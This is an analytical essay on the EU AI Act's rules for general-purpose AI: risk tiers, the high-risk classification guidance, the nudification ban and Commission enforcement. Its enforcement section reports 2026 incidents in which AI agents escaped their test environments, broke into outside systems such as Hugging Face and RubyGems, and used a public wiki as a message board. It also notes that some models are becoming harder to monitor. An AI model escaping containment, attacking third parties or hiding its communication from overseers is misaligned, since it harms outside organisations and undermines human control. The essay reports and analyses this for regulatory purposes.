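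Even the basic structure would be new for many companies. Stelling and colleagues gave a median score of 0% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, and only Anthropic described a similar position in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit. These scores are based on published documents, so a company that scored 0% may still have an auditor whom its framework does not mention.

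### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The main criticism of the safety chapter is that developers set their own limits and then judge whether they have stayed within them. In the cyberattack example, the developer wrote the three tiers, decided what each one required and concluded that its model was safe enough to sell. The Code would also allow a competitor with an equally capable model to write different tiers and reach a different conclusion.

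The published frameworks support the criticism. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, scored them against 65 weighted criteria based on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the greatest risk it is willing to accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" with no stated way to measure them. For important steps such as pausing development, most companies promised only that they "may consider" them or would act "as appropriate".

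These scores measure what companies promise in public, which may differ from what they do and from the unredacted framework that the AI Office receives. The criteria come from a proposal that one of the paper's authors helped write, so a low score partly means that a company manages risk in another way. However, a company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%, three times the median, so lack of knowledge cannot explain the whole gap.

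The usual reply is that there is no agreed measure of acceptable risk that the Code could have adopted. Levy and Perl (2026) found in *Bounding the Black Box* that no major set of AI rules specifies acceptable risk in measurable terms. They contrast this with aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. They want a public authority to set a maximum probability of failure for each AI system and its conditions of use, and propose statistical tests to check whether a system stays below it.

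The proposal would be useful for a car's braking system, its own test case, but would not help much with the power company. Its method measures how often random disturbances cause a system to fail. It excludes deliberate attacks like those of the criminals, who keep trying until something works. Aviation engineers also have decades of data on failures, while large attacks carried out with AI are too new for anyone to calculate a reliable frequency. Khutsishvili goes further and argues that assigning probabilities to the harms of such models gives regulators false confidence. If she is right, an official limit of one attack in a thousand years would have very little meaning despite its apparent precision.

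The reply is therefore a reason for leaving a number out of the Code, but not for having every company write its own tiers. Testers can measure whether a model can break into a standard test network without help, and the AI Office could publish common tiers for cyberattacks based on such tests. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) makes the related complaint that the Code requires measurable tiers but gives companies too little guidance on turning them into a working system. Common tiers would be harder to write for manipulation, where researchers agree less on what to measure, but that is no reason to delay them for cyberattacks.

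Common tiers would also reduce a problem with marginal risk, the danger a model adds compared with some baseline, such as a competitor's model. Companies increasingly judge models this way, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that if the baseline keeps moving, the total danger can grow without anyone noticing. Each new model may be only slightly better at cyberattacks than the last, while the tenth is far more dangerous than the first. The Code limits this by tying tiers to capability. Companies also have to record and explain every change to their framework, which should make it harder to weaken a tier quietly. But the Code still allows a moving baseline for security, since a developer need not protect a model from theft if anyone can download a more capable one.

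The second half of the criticism, that companies judge themselves, is only partly right. Outside evaluators normally test the model, and the AI Office can read the full report and ask for more samples. The Office has also worked on how qualified and independent the evaluators should be, the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. But the developer chooses the evaluators and makes the final decision. Public statements add little check. In July 2026 OpenAI explained how its safety work matched the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*), but that was the company's own account.

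The open letter summarised by Uuk makes the same point about the most demanding duties, which it says rest on companies' own declarations. It calls for the EU to be able to verify companies' claims, for example about training compute and test results. This is more achievable than a universal limit on risk. The AI Office could repeat a developer's cyberattack tests to check whether the model reaches only the second tier, even if nobody agrees on how dangerous that tier is.

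## When a general purpose system falls into the high-risk or prohibited tier

The Code of Practice and the compute thresholds apply to models. A chatbot built on a model is an AI system, so the Act's use-based tiers can also apply to it. It becomes high-risk if its provider offers it for a use listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, or if another organisation repurposes it for such a use. Since 2 December 2026, a general image generator can be prohibited if it lacks adequate safeguards against making sexual images of real people without their consent.

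### Who becomes the provider under Article 25

In the simplest case, a company advertises its general chatbot to recruiters as a way to rank applicants. Recruitment is then one of the chatbot's intended purposes, so the company is the provider of a high-risk system even though most customers use the chatbot for other things. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task. Sorting applications by date might qualify, but ranking applicants would not.

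Article 25 deals with cases where someone other than the original provider is responsible. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party may take on the provider's duties if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
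- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk.

The last item extends the 2021 proposal, which covered a change of purpose only if the system was already high-risk. For example, a university might buy a general chatbot, give it standing instructions for marking exams and use it on students' scripts. If the chatbot was not already high-risk, the university becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to test it, document it and assess its conformity.

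It is less clear whether a recruiter who pastes fifty applications into a chat window and asks for the best five takes over the provider's duties. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider writes about it, and the recruiter has not changed that. But Article 25 explicitly mentions general-purpose systems, which would achieve little if a customer's new use never counted as a change of purpose. The digital rights group CDT Europe asked the Commission to specify when a deployer takes over the provider's duties in this way, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

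The AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the article in July 2026. When the duties pass to a new provider, the original one must supply adequate technical documentation, describe the system's known limitations and ways of failing, and provide access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is "not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". The exclusion clause in the Council's 2022 text had a similar effect. A university that ignores such a notice takes on all the duties of a provider without any right to the developer's help.

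The firm with the hiring tool is in a better position because it sells its own product and gets only the model from a supplier. Under Article 25(4), the firm and the supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is hard to see how a written agreement would work for open models, because a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download may never learn that the firm exists.

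### Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines

The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. They are not binding, but national authorities would use them to decide which systems are high-risk. Paragraph 12 covers general-purpose systems and other systems with several purposes.

An authority would first read everything the provider has written about the system, including its instructions, contracts, terms of service, advertisements and technical documentation. If the provider presents the system there as useful for almost anything and does not consistently limit or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose is "deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases", and the system is high-risk. The Commission adds that this applies in particular where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

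A provider can avoid high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses, but it must describe those limits clearly, concretely and consistently in all its materials. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the company's examples or marketing promote the excluded uses.

Paragraph 12 would place a chatbot in the high-risk tier if the company named no particular purpose for it, whereas the 2021 proposal left such a chatbot outside that tier. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes.

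### Three versions of one chatbot

Imagine that a developer sells the same chatbot in three ways.

The first version is **sold for any use**, on a website that calls it an assistant for every task at work and mentions no limits. The chatbot can rank applicants and mark exams, and some customers will predictably ask it to. It is therefore high-risk under paragraph 12. The developer would have to meet the high-risk requirements for hiring, education and any other listed use within the chatbot's purpose. Boine and Rolnick's objection that no developer can prepare for so many uses then applies again. The Commission has deferred the question of how providers should comply to later guidelines.

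The second version is **restricted only in its terms of service**, which forbid every use in Annex III. The sales page shows a manager asking the chatbot to pick the strongest of forty CVs, so this version is high-risk too. The case would be closer if the developer removed the picture of the manager but kept the slogan about every task at work. The slogan doesn't explicitly promote recruitment, but it contradicts the terms, and the Commission wants the limits to be coherent across all materials.

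The third version is **restricted in practice**. The developer excludes the listed uses in all its materials, has trained the model to refuse to rank applicants or grade students, and closes the accounts of business customers who submit CVs in bulk. This version is not high-risk. A recruiter who gets around the refusals has given the chatbot a new purpose and, on the broader reading of Article 25, becomes its provider.

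| Version of the chatbot | High-risk as sold? | Who has the provider's duties when a recruiter ranks applicants with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sold for anything | Yes | The developer |
| Restricted on paper | Yes | The developer |
| Restricted in practice | No | The recruiter, on the broader reading of Article 25 |

Paragraph 12 therefore also determines which company is responsible. If Article 25 covers the recruiter in the third version, a rejected applicant could hold some company to the Act's requirements in every version, which was not the case under the 2021 proposal.

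The technical measures in the third version may go further than the draft requires. Paragraph 12 covers how a provider presents its product, so a company could arguably comply with consistent documents and without the technical blocks that Spain's November 2023 draft would have required. But a provider whose chatbot readily ranks job applicants would find it harder to convince an authority that it seriously meant to exclude recruitment.

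### Would nearly every general system become high-risk?

Business groups warned during the consultation that the draft could put general-purpose AI in the high-risk tier, as Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*. They fear that a chatbot would be classified as high-risk just because it can read a CV, which almost any capable chatbot can do. In September 2026 BSA, a trade association for software companies, asked the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses. It wants classification to depend on a system's intended purpose, not on what other companies do with it.

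The draft contains a good argument for the industry's side. In paragraph 10, the Commission distinguishes the intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside that purpose, but two paragraphs later it treats foreseeability as a reason to count a use as intended. The Act's history also helps the industry, because the negotiators left the Council's test of possible high-risk use out of the final text. Guidelines cannot put it back, and a provider could make this argument before the Court of Justice.

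Dantas makes the opposing case in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*. Dantas, who represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the forum that advises the Commission on the Act, thinks the industry is attacking a rule that the Commission did not write. A system is high-risk if its provider presents it as able to do anything and does not genuinely limit the listed uses, not just because it is capable. Providers can comply for the high-risk parts, treat the whole system as high-risk, or build a version that blocks the listed uses. Dantas argues that they cannot say such limits are impossible, because they already train their models to refuse questions about bombs and biological weapons.

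Dantas is right about the wording, but the task is harder than the comparison with weapons suggests. A request for nerve agent instructions is fairly easy to recognise, whereas a request to compare two CVs could come from a recruiter, a careers adviser or an applicant deciding which version to send. A filter that stopped every recruiter would also refuse many harmless requests, and users sometimes get around even the filters for weapons. However, the Commission's draft does not require a perfect filter.

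The industry is probably right that many general chatbots would be high-risk as companies sell them now. But a company that advertises its chatbot to recruiters has little reason to complain when the rules for recruitment apply to it. The objection is stronger for a company that advertises no particular use. BSA's amendment might not help even that company, because the preceding sentence in paragraph 12 would still treat a broadly marketed system as high-risk. The Commission would help more by listing measures that count as a genuine exclusion, so that providers know in advance whether they have done enough.

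The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and BSA was still asking for changes to the draft in September. No final version appears to be public as of early December, so the Commission has neither adopted nor dropped paragraph 12.

### Later duties and a larger role for the AI Office

Nobody has to comply with the high-risk requirements yet. The AI Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 25 was also postponed, so the recruiter and the university do not have a provider's duties yet.

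The main reason was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act*, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. The firm with the hiring tool would have had to work out for itself what counts as adequate accuracy or human oversight. But the new dates are fixed, so the firm may face the same problem in December 2027 if the remaining standards are late again.

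Some older systems have even longer to comply. If a provider lawfully sold the first unit of a high-risk system before a cut-off date, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements until it changes that design significantly. This exemption suits a machine that stays the same for ten years, but a chatbot whose developer replaces the underlying model every few months would probably lose it quickly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

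The Omnibus also changed who supervises general-purpose systems. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising a system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. Exceptions cover AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The AI Office is also responsible for any AI system that is, or is built into, a very large platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT qualifies on both grounds because OpenAI develops both ChatGPT and its models, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine.

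National authorities supervise most other companies, including a firm that builds its hiring tool on another company's model and a recruiter who uses ChatGPT. If an authority suspects a breach by the developer, it can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act.

This division makes paragraph 12 more important. If a developer sells its own chatbot for any use and a recruiter uses it to rank applicants, the developer is the provider and answers to the AI Office. If the developer has genuinely excluded recruitment, the recruiter may be the provider and answer to a national authority. Each authority could conclude that the case belongs to the other. The AI Act requires them to cooperate, but they would first have to agree on what the chatbot is for.

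### How the Grok scandal led to a new ban

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added image editing to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Within days, people were using it to make realistic sexual images of women and girls who had not consented, and regulators said some showed minors. The Paris non-profit AI Forensics estimated that users generated at least 6,700 sexual images on 5 and 6 January, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. A Commission spokesperson called the content "appalling" and "clearly illegal".

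The Act's existing tiers did not fit the problem. None of its eight bans covered such images, and Annex III does not list photo editing. The transparency rules for deepfakes would at most have required telling viewers that an image was artificial, which does little to help the person in it. The duties on systemic risk cover only dangers specific to the most capable models, but much weaker models can also undress someone in a photograph. The DSA applied to X, but not clearly to Grok itself.

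Lawmakers responded by adding a ban. The Next Web credits a coalition of 57 members of the European Parliament, and Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* names Michael McNamara, the Irish member who steered the Omnibus through the Parliament, as its leader. The centre-right and centre-left groups reached a deal on 11 March 2026, and the ban has applied since 2 December. It took effect less than a year after xAI released the feature, which is fast for EU legislation, partly because an amendment to the Act was already under way when the scandal began. The Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, now lists nine prohibited practices.

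The ban covers two kinds of material. One is child sexual abuse material. The other is realistic images, video, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexual activity, without that person's explicit consent. A provider may not sell a system that generates either kind if:

1. generating it is the system's intended purpose; or
2. it is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

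The second condition matters most for general-purpose systems because it applies regardless of the provider's intentions. An image editor with no filters could be illegal even if its maker advertises it only for holiday photographs. Grok's editing feature in early January would probably have met the condition, since users needed no technical skill and got the same kind of result thousands of times.

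The recitals of the Omnibus list possible safeguards, such as removing harmful images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, detecting abuse, and letting people report it. Safeguards are adequate if they are in line with the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or others report. Which measures are reasonable depends partly on how the provider releases the system, because the maker of a downloadable model cannot fix copies on other people's computers.

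A general-purpose image editor with strong filters can stay on the market even if someone occasionally gets past them, as long as the provider takes reasonable steps to fix the weakness. A deployer who gets past the filters to make images covered by the ban also breaks it. But a pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home is not a deployer under the Act, so that is a matter for criminal law. The company behind the app is still subject to the ban.

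Lawmakers tried to exempt legitimate uses. The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoons, medical images made with the patient's consent, or edits to an existing image that expose no more than the original did. Testers can try to make a system produce child abuse material to check its safeguards, if national law gives them a defence.

This harm is easier to ban than most others that general-purpose systems cause, because people can usually recognise a sexual image of a real person whatever product made it. Whether a ranking of job applicants is unfair depends on the job, the applicants and the alternatives, so lawmakers could not ban unfair rankings in the same way. But such a ban is slow to help the first victims. The Commission can add some high-risk uses to Annex III by itself, but the Parliament and the Council must amend the Act to add a prohibition. They did so here only after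 thousands of images had appeared.

A company that breaks the ban on nudification apps can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission's guidelines on what counts as an adequate safeguard are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. On the first day of the ban, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of such apps.

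A day later, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, but sites built to undress people were never likely to close voluntarily. The Commission's requests to app stores and search engines therefore make sense, because these companies have more to lose and control how many people find the apps.

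### Agents that choose their own tasks

The new ban depends on what a system produces, but the high-risk tier still depends on what the system is for, which is hard to determine when an AI agent chooses its own tasks.

Suppose a small company buys an agent sold as an office assistant. The owner gives it access to her email and calendar and tells it to deal with everything that arrived during her holiday. The inbox contains sixty applications for a job. The agent ranks them, invites three people to interviews and rejects the rest.

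Suppose a general purpose AI agent ranked job applicants without being asked to. A tool that does this would normally be high-risk, but it is hard to say who gave the agent that purpose. Its provider may never have mentioned recruitment. The agent's owner did not ask for a ranking, so she probably did not change its purpose under Article 25. The agent chose the task itself, but it cannot have duties under the Act because it is not a person or company. A provider also has to assess a high-risk system before selling it, whereas this use began months after the sale and may have lasted a minute.

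The general principles in the draft guidelines do not mention agents, but paragraph 12 would apply to a general-purpose agent. An agent that can operate ordinary office software can feasibly be used for hiring, grading and many other listed purposes. If its provider advertises it for general office work and excludes no uses, the agent is high-risk and the provider is responsible for the sixty applications. That settles who is responsible, but it would put most general agents in the high-risk tier.

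The owner never asked for a ranking, so a provider that wanted to keep its agent out of the tier would have to restrict more than user requests. It could make the agent check each step before taking it. When the agent reached the applications, it would leave them unsorted and tell the owner they were there.

Asking the owner to approve the agent's ranking would not change whether the agent is high-risk. The Irish law firm Arthur Cox notes that under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect a system's classification, because it does not change what the system is for. An agent sold for recruitment is therefore high-risk even if a person confirms every rejection. This is sensible, because someone who returns from holiday to sixty applications may well approve whatever list the agent suggests. In its comments on the draft, CDT Europe raised the danger of relying too heavily on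 a machine's output.

Agents also use other systems. The office assistant might send the applications to a separate tool that summarises documents. BSA objects that under the draft's passages on complex systems, a low-risk component could become high-risk merely because another company makes it part of a high-risk system. This is a fair objection for the summary tool's maker, who cannot know which agents will use it or why. But if the tool leaves out foreign qualifications, the ranking will be unfair, and the agent's provider needs to know about it. Article 25(4) deals with this through a written agreement between the two companies, but they have no chance to sign one beforehand if the agent finds the tool on the internet halfway through a task.

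The agent's access rights might be a better guide to its purpose than its advertising, because the customer sets them before the agent starts work. A company that connects an agent to its applicant database has a fairly obvious purpose, and an authority could reasonably treat that as repurposing the agent for recruitment under Article 25. The test would miss some cases, including the one in the example, where the owner gave the agent access only to her email and calendar but the applications happened to be in her inbox.

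## Enforcement since August 2026 and the incidents involving AI agents

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. By early December it appears to have used only its mildest formal power, the request for information. Some of its questions concern AI agents that got into other organisations' computer systems while being tested by their developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that its developer has not yet released.

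### From a request for information to a fine

The Commission supervises model providers through its AI Office, which can begin with an informal "structured dialogue". The first formal step is a request for information, which can cover the documentation the Act requires, including the safety records for a model with systemic risk, and anything else the Commission needs to check compliance. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires the request to state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

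The AI Office can then evaluate the model by testing it. Article 92 (ai-act-law.eu) allows this if the provider's answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The panel has up to 60 independent experts and can issue an alert by simple majority, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). A third of its members can also ask the Commission to send a request for information.

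*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for evaluating a model, lets the European Commission ask for the model's parameters, its source code, the servers that run it and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, because a provider that knew the test questions could train the model to pass. If the Commission hires outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. Under the Code of Practice, by contrast, the provider chooses its own evaluators.

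The European Commission's *Article 93* lists the measures that can follow. The Commission can request that a provider:

- comply with its duties on documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The Act calls these requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. The provider can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

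The first item on the list does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties for the most capable models. The Commission can therefore tell a provider to publish a missing training summary without testing the model, but it must evaluate the model before ordering better safeguards. The AI Office's ability to test models therefore matters more than the place of testing in the middle of the procedure suggests.

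Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The maximum is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and the €15 million maximum applies only to providers with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can fine a provider for breaking the rules, giving a misleading answer, refusing access to a model, or failing to carry out a measure. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

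The Commission does not have to follow these steps in order. It can investigate a systemic risk without waiting for an unsatisfactory answer, and use all its other powers before it opens proceedings for a fine. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence appears on first examination to show a breach.

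### The incidents of 2026

Five incidents or groups of incidents became public between July and September.

| Date | Developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May, made public on 11 September | OpenAI | Agents left their test environment and attacked RubyGems, a public library of software |
| July | OpenAI | Two models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets |
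| Summer | Anthropic | A model got into the systems of three outside organisations |
| Confirmed on 5 September | OpenAI | Agents used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board |
| Announced on 18 September | Google | A Gemini model got into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test |

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, called the Hugging Face break-in the first documented case of an agent escaping a test and attacking another company's working systems, but the earlier RubyGems attack was not yet public at the time. The dates of the RubyGems and wiki disclosures come from Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, and the account of Google's case comes from Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

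These incidents resemble the Code of Practice's loss of control category more than ordinary misuse, since no customer had asked for an attack. They also don't fit the usual picture of how AI harms people. The Act's use-based tiers are based on a product that somebody sells or uses for a purpose, but Hugging Face was neither a customer nor a user of the models that broke into it.

Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act, according to a report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On 7 September the Commission confirmed to Reuters that OpenAI had also filed a report about the wiki. Commission spokesperson Regnier would not say when it arrived. Cornelißen notes that the timing matters because OpenAI's leadership had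 reportedly known about the wiki for weeks before publicly confirming the incident.

The Commission later acknowledged that OpenAI had not reported the May attack on RubyGems. Soares treats this as a failure to file a report that the Act required. If Soares is right, the reporting duty covers at least some accidents during testing. OpenAI's other reports are weaker evidence for this, because a cautious company may report an incident without accepting that it had to.

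OpenAI could also argue that the power to fine, which began in August 2026, does not extend to earlier conduct. The duties for model providers had been in force since August 2025, before the RubyGems and Hugging Face attacks. This defence would be weaker for a missing report than for the attack itself, because a company that still has not reported an incident is arguably still in breach. The procedural regulation gives the Commission five years to impose a fine. For continuing conduct, that period starts on the day the conduct ends, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

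### The first requests and the warning of a recall

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, found the AI Office very cooperative before August. He thinks the letters show that it now expects providers to have their documents ready.

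The AI Office also opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for downstream providers. The firm with the hiring tool could already seek help through the downstream provider channel if its supplier refuses to explain the model's limitations.

More than 30 providers received requests, according to Agence Europe. Regnier described two strands, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency. The Commission also pressed providers that had not published the required summary of their training data.

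Accounts of who received the letters differ. Agence Europe reported that they went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Both accounts could be true if many more companies received copyright requests than safety requests, as Euractiv's description of an avalanche of copyright requests suggests.

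When a journalist asked Regnier about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, he answered that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He said the Commission could evaluate models, demand that providers reduce risks and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen points out that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. At that time, the Commission had not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request.

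By 9 October the AI Office had demanded information from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation into both. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient, according to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report. Because the request is now formal, a false answer can lead to a fine, and an inadequate one would allow the AI Office to evaluate the models.

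In November the Commission asked both companies for further information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security, according to a report in Rapporteur that Uuk summarises. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The scientific panel had discussed the same problem, loss of control, and AI systems that improve themselves at a special meeting on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

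Months after the Hugging Face break-in, the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been. The companies had told it about some, but the RubyGems case became public because outside researchers published it.

### Does the Act apply to a model in testing?

The Act's text offers some support to both sides. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on a system or model before it is placed on the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model has a similar exception. Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101*, a provider is someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. A company that has only tested a model is therefore not yet its provider.

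Lawyers cited by Constantin conclude that the exclusion puts testing out of the Act's reach. The *New York Times*, as summarised by Uuk, found it unclear whether the Act covered the Hugging Face break-in, because the Act generally exempts tests before release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation whose concepts, such as placing on the market, fit badly when a model has affected real systems without ever entering the market.

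The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

Several provisions support the view that these duties apply before a model is released. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. The negotiators added the reference to development to Spain's draft. The duty to notify the Commission about a model can arise before training ends. The duty to protect a model against theft would make little sense if it began only at release.

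The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this is a weak argument for denying the exclusion to an escaped agent. The Act uses the phrase for planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, for its intended purpose and with the aim of collecting data. An agent that escaped from a closed test environment was not taking part in such a trial.

The two readings can be reconciled for a model that later reaches the market. Under the exclusion, the developer does not have to meet the Act's requirements for each experiment. But when it releases the model, it becomes the provider and has to show that it managed the risks of development, including any escape. On this view, the Commission can examine a test afterwards, and perhaps before release once the developer has notified it of the model. The Commission's reading is better here because the word "development"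 in Article 55 would otherwise have almost no effect.

Applying the Act's provider obligations is much harder to defend when a developer abandons a model after an accident, because the model is never placed on the market and so never has a provider. The Commission could still ask OpenAI about such an escape, because it provides other models and the escape is evidence of how well it manages risk in general. But the Commission could not order a withdrawal, since there would be no model on the market to withdraw. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company can also say it has shut the model down and now uses a different one.

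In the Hugging Face case, Stan identifies one of the two models as Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on the EU market when the test took place, the exclusion for testing before release would not cover it, and the dispute would concern only the second model.

Pandit thinks the more important question is how to prevent the next incident. He suggests that regulators say which safeguards they could require, possibly including limits on a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem. He also proposes checking whether companies keep their promises under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. The Code requires security measures during development and treats the model as a possible insider threat, so a model's escape from a test is directly relevant to it. But the Code is voluntary, so a signatory can withdraw, and it cannot extend the Act to models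 that the Act excludes.

### Models kept inside the company or released to a few

Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model, which is good at finding flaws in software, decides not to sell it, and its own programmers use it to write code for the company's next chatbot.

Recital 97 of the Act says that the duties should not apply to a model used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Commission could rely on that sentence, or argue that a model which writes most of a chatbot's code is essential to the chatbot. The developer would reply that a recital cannot override the definition of a provider. It could also argue that the model is useful but not essential, because programmers were writing code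 for chatbots long before the model existed.

The developer probably has the stronger case on the wording. The result is unsatisfactory because an agent that works inside the company every day, with access to its code and the internet, may have more opportunities to escape than one in a short test. People outside the company face the same risk whether or not it sells the model.

Suppose the developer gives the model to forty vetted security firms, ten of them in the EU, free for the first six months. This would count as making it available on the market. The definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* covers any supply, paid or free, for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, and it sets no minimum number of customers. The developer therefore has all the duties of a provider, and a recall could take the model away from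 the ten European firms.

If all forty firms are outside the EU, the model is not on the EU market, and the arguments about unreleased models apply again. A developer could avoid the Commission's strongest powers this way, but European companies would have to defend against attackers without a tool that their American competitors could use.

Whether a model has been released is less clear if its only European recipient is a public body that tests it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, according to Cornelißen. A developer that lends a model to an agency for a safety check is not obviously supplying it for use on the market. If the Commission treated that as a release, developers would have a reason to refuse such checks.

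| Situation | Can the Commission ask for information? | Can it withdraw or recall the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Released in the EU, escapes during a later test | Yes | Yes |
| In testing, release planned | Probably, at least after notification | No, but it may be able to block the release |
| Used only inside a company that sells other models | Disputed, though it can ask about the company's general safety practices | Probably not |
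| Supplied to selected firms in the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Supplied only to firms outside the EU | Disputed | No |

The entry on blocking a release is based on the procedural regulation, which mentions preventing a model "from being made available on the market". This wording suggests that the Commission expects to act before release. But the regulation implements the AI Act and cannot extend it, so a developer could still challenge such an order before the Court of Justice.

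Other laws may help the victims. Gori mentions the revised product liability directive, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. He asks whether an AI company should only have to say it did not want the escape, or whether somebody should examine what it did to prevent one. The second approach is preferable because no developer wants its agents to break into another company, so the first defence would always succeed.

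### How many people enforce the rules

In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to figures from Virkkunen cited in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan put the unit's staff at 36 in late July, and the *New York Times* put it at about 40 in late September. The small differences may come from how each source counted, but these figures show no sign that the unit grew much over the summer.

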